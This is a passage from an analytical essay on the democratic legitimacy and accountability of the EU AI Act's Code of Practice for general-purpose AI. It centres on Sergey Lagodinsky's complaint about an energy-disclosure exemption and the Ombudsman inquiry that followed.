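Ebers also assumed that the Code could take effect only through an implementing act. This was a natural reading of the Act at the time, but the Commission relied on the adequacy assessment instead. He mainly warned that the Commission must not use an implementing act to add to the legislation, and he thought the draft Code did add to it. Since there was no implementing act, that limit never applied directly.

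But an implementing act would also have required a committee vote by member states and allowed Parliament to object that the text went too far. The Code had neither check, so the critic who thought its procedure too loose had assumed a stricter final review than the one that took place.

### What defenders of the process say

The co-chair for copyright thinks the process's input legitimacy is fairly solid, because stakeholders, independent experts, the Commission and the member states on the AI Board all supported the result. He is more worried about accountability, since there was no formal vote and nobody controlled all three key steps of writing, signing and approving the Code.

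His view of input legitimacy is generous. He considers the positive assessments by the Commission and the Board its strongest source, but these came after the drafting was over, when the two bodies could only approve or reject the text. In Scharpf's sense, input means that the people affected by a rule helped to shape it. Governments can provide some of that indirectly because voters elect them, but those on the Board joined the process late.

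The signatures show that companies could accept the rules, which matters for whether the rules will work. But they aren't evidence that the rules protect anyone, and a very weak code might have attracted more signatures. The authors' federations had explicitly refused to lend the Code legitimacy unless the text improved. Counting "stakeholders" as supporters is therefore more accurate for the companies that signed than for many of the people the copyright chapter was supposed to help.

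He is more convincing on accountability, because official descriptions of the Code differ on whose text it is. The Commission attributes it to 13 independent experts, while the commissioner responsible called it "co-designed by AI stakeholders". The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* describes the Code as a set of guidelines that industry, civil society and academia drew up. *Energy and resource efficiency*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, credits the AI Board with publishing the Transparency chapter. An ordinary reader therefore has little chance of knowing who is responsible for a bad sentence in the Code.

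He links part of the problem to speed. The drafting took place almost entirely online, often at short notice and across time zones, with hundreds of submissions made through a platform. This let people from several continents take part in a process that lasted less than a year. It also meant that a great many people each contributed a little, and few could say afterwards what effect their contribution had.

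Chatham House is more enthusiastic in its August 2025 comment, which describes the process as transparent and inclusive, and as a "playbook for democratically making decisions about AI" from which other governments can learn. It acknowledges complaints that American companies had privileged access and that the pace and the technical knowledge required kept people out, but treats these as lessons for the next attempt rather than reasons to reject the method.

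The process can fairly be called inclusive, at least by the standards of technical rule-making. It was transparent about the drafts, but not about the comments, the legal advice or the provider workshops. "Participatory" would have been a more accurate word than "democratic", because voters did not choose the chairs and participants could not vote on the text.

Chatham House wanted the AI Office and the people who designed the Code to report on three problems: how to keep an inclusive consultation from becoming overcrowded, which meetings should be open and which closed, and how to deal with lobbying by some of the world's most powerful companies. It also wanted the AI Office to share its lessons with bodies such as the OECD and the international network of AI safety institutes. Another government would need those answers before it could sensibly copy the process. The AI Office does not appear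 to have published such a report.

Still, the praise is partly justified. In most of the world, developers of advanced models write their own safety policies and decide whom to consult. The Code went through three public drafts with nearly a thousand participants, which gave the public far more opportunity to take part.

Defenders can also point to the law behind the Code. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the AI Act as "democratically legitimised". Parliament and the Council voted for it and chose to leave the detail to codes of practice. Some of the Act's legitimacy carries over to the Code, particularly to measures that only explain how to meet a duty clearly stated in the Act. It carries over less well when the chairs had to settle something the legislators left open, such as how much effort a company owes to authors. It shouldn't carry over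 at all if the Code lets companies do less than the Act requires.

### Who can correct a single provision

A member of the European Parliament believed he had found such a case. His complaint about how much electricity AI models use became the best available test of accountability under the Code.

The Act requires providers to include a model's energy consumption in their technical documentation. The Bundesnetzagentur explains that a provider that doesn't know the figure can base one on the computing resources it used. For example, a company that rents 10,000 chips for 60 days, each drawing 0.7 kilowatts, can estimate that the chips consumed about 10,000 megawatt-hours, not counting cooling. The Code has a form for recording such figures, but it appears to exempt providers from giving one in certain circumstances.

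Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green who had followed the Act throughout the legislative process, called this a loophole. He wanted the Commission to fix it in the adequacy assessment, as *EU lawmaker slams AI Act's code of practice over energy consumption 'loophole'* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported on 29 July. Three days later the Commission and the AI Board found the Code adequate. Lagodinsky then complained to the Ombudsman that the exemption broke the law and made the transparency duty unenforceable, as *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in October.

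His reading looks fairly strong. The Act already has a fallback for missing data, so a further exemption is hard to justify unless a provider can't even find out how much computing it used. That could happen if a supplier refuses to share the information, but the provider could make sharing it a condition of the contract.

The Commission replied to him mainly that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate and had no power to amend it to match the Act, according to the European Ombudsman.

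It would be unfair to change the companies' commitments after they had signed, and independent authorship would mean little if officials could rewrite any sentence they disliked. These are reasons not to amend the Code, but the Commission could still have assessed its parts separately. It could have found the Code adequate except for the energy exemption, and told companies to follow the Act on that point. The rules on standards allow something similar. If a member state or Parliament objects to part of a harmonised standard, the Commission can publish the reference "with restriction", so that the faulty part brings no legal benefit.

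The Commission's position also seems hard to reconcile with its earlier actions. It accepted xAI's signature on only one of the three chapters, which treats the Code as divisible. It also approved a Code that leaves out the public summary of training content, because a separate template covered that duty. It apparently considered parts of the Code separately when doing so helped get the Code signed and approved.

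The Ombudswoman opened her inquiry on 19 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies*. She asked the Commission to answer the complaint about energy and to explain why it thought it could not assess individual elements. She asked how the Commission would decide whether to approve the Code by implementing act, which Lagodinsky had also suggested so that the Code would apply uniformly across the EU. She wanted a first meeting by 20 March.

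The last question became moot while the inquiry was still open, because the amendment that abolished implementing acts for approving codes took effect on 27 July. On 8 October the European Ombudsman announced that she had closed the inquiry and had encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's objectives on energy consumption data.

Encouragement is about the mildest response an ombudsman can give. The European Ombudsman can investigate, criticise and recommend, and EU institutions often follow its advice, but it cannot change the Code or order the Commission to do anything.

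Several others could deal with a faulty provision, though none of them easily:

- The chairs wrote it, but their job ended in July 2025.
- The signatories can discuss what it means in their taskforce, but they have little reason to make their own duties stricter.
- The Commission can change the text through the regular review. It can also replace the Code with common rules if it finds the Code inadequate, which is a drastic remedy for one bad exemption.
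- The Commission can publish its own reading of the Act in guidelines. For energy it has a more specific tool, because Article 53, as adopted in 2024, lets it set binding methods for measuring consumption by delegated act, a type of measure that Parliament or the Council can veto.
- The Commission can enforce the Act directly. Since signing creates no presumption of compliance, a company that leaves out its energy figure could in theory still be in breach, even if it followed the Code exactly.

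Realistically, then, only the Commission can provide a remedy, and it approved the exemption itself. Enforcement would also be hard on a company that had relied on a text the Commission had called adequate, so guidelines or a delegated act would be fairer.

Challenging the Code in court is possible but difficult. Digital Policy Alert lists the Commission's adequacy assessment as an "Opinion", and the EU treaties exclude opinions from direct actions for annulment. This isn't an absolute barrier, because the EU Court of Justice considers a document's effects as well as its title. In *Fédération bancaire française*, a 2021 case about banking guidelines, it also held that national courts can ask it to rule on the validity of guidelines that nobody can challenge directly. Someone would first need a real dispute in a national court that depended on the Code. A writer suing over copyright might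 have one, but it is hard to think of who could sue over a missing energy figure.

Lagodinsky knew the Act well, had a parliamentary office to support him and objected within three weeks of the Code's publication. The inquiry still didn't end until more than 14 months after his first criticism. A small association with the same complaint would probably have found it harder even to reach the end of an inquiry.
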